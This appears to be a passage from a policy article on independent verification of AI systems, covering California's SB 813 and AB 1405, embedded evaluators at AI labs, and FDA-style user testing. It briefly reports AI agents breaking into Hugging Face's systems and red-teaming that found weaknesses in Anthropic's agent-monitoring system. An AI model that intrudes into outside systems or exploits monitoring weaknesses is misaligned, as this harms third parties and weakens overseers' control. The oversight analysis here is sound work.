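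California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations". The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, measures and methods they would use, so an organisation could propose trials with people. But developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have some reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards. The law doesn't give researchers a right to test a product without the developer's agreement.

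A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past year. They must tell the company about any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor who saw no data on users could list that as a gap, but the law does not require the company to provide the data. A university trial of how well people use a chatbot would not normally count as such an audit, so the registration rule should not restrict it.

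Kalkar and colleagues list eight US state and federal laws and bills on independent verification. Only three, one in Illinois and two federal proposals, provide for regular audits of leading developers or their models, and all three concern catastrophic risk. Connecticut's law, passed in May, comes closer to addressing human-interaction risk. It sets up a pilot in which up to five organisations can assess whole AI systems, not only models, against standards the state will write. Those standards could call for tests with people.

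Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to apply only to the version, purpose and group of users that the evaluator tested. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and a good result for the first use would provide little evidence about the second. This rule would stop a company from citing a test with doctors as evidence that a chatbot is safe for patients.

### Evaluators inside the company

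In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei made the promise first and committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

Two earlier visits suggest what such access can achieve. In March, one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or examine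 the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

The investigators also depended on the company for computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An evaluator who cannot pay for this much computing has to accept it from the company under investigation.

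Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. This would be a clear improvement on letting the company decide what to release. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical. They warn that evaluators who work inside developers may adopt the developers' questions in place of their own, and note that disagreements over publishing have already arisen.

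Both papers describe pledges of access to a company, with no promise of research with users. Charnock and colleagues want the first assessments to examine how developers monitor and restrict their own AI agents, and whether models behave as intended. Evaluators with an employee's access could still help with human-interaction risk, for example by asking how many replies OpenAI graded in its live experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol and self-harm. But they will not learn from a company's files whether parents read its alerts if the company has never studied this.

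### Two models for testing with people

A regulator can call for tests with users and still leave the testing to the manufacturer, as the FDA does for medical devices. Its 2016 guidance recommends that makers of devices such as infusion pumps test the final design with people who represent its real users. Participants work under realistic conditions and carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA suggests at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and advises companies not to use their own employees as participants. It then reviews the results.

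Under a similar rule, the maker of a coding agent would have to show that programmers notice a dangerous command, and a company that offers parental alerts would have to show that parents understand them. Software changes more often than an infusion pump, so regulators would have to decide which updates required a new test. They might require one for a new approval screen but not for a small correction to the model.

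NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing and red-teaming with field testing in ordinary use. Field testing can reveal uses that nobody planned for, while an FDA-style test shows whether people can complete a known task safely. But ARIA is a research programme, so a developer doesn't need its approval to release a product.

A test with 15 people, the FDA's size, can detect common problems. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will run into a problem that affects 10% of users (1 − 0.9^15). In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so about 13 of 15 people would have done so. Fifteen people would be far too few to measure the fall from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated, or to find a harm that affects one user in 1,000.
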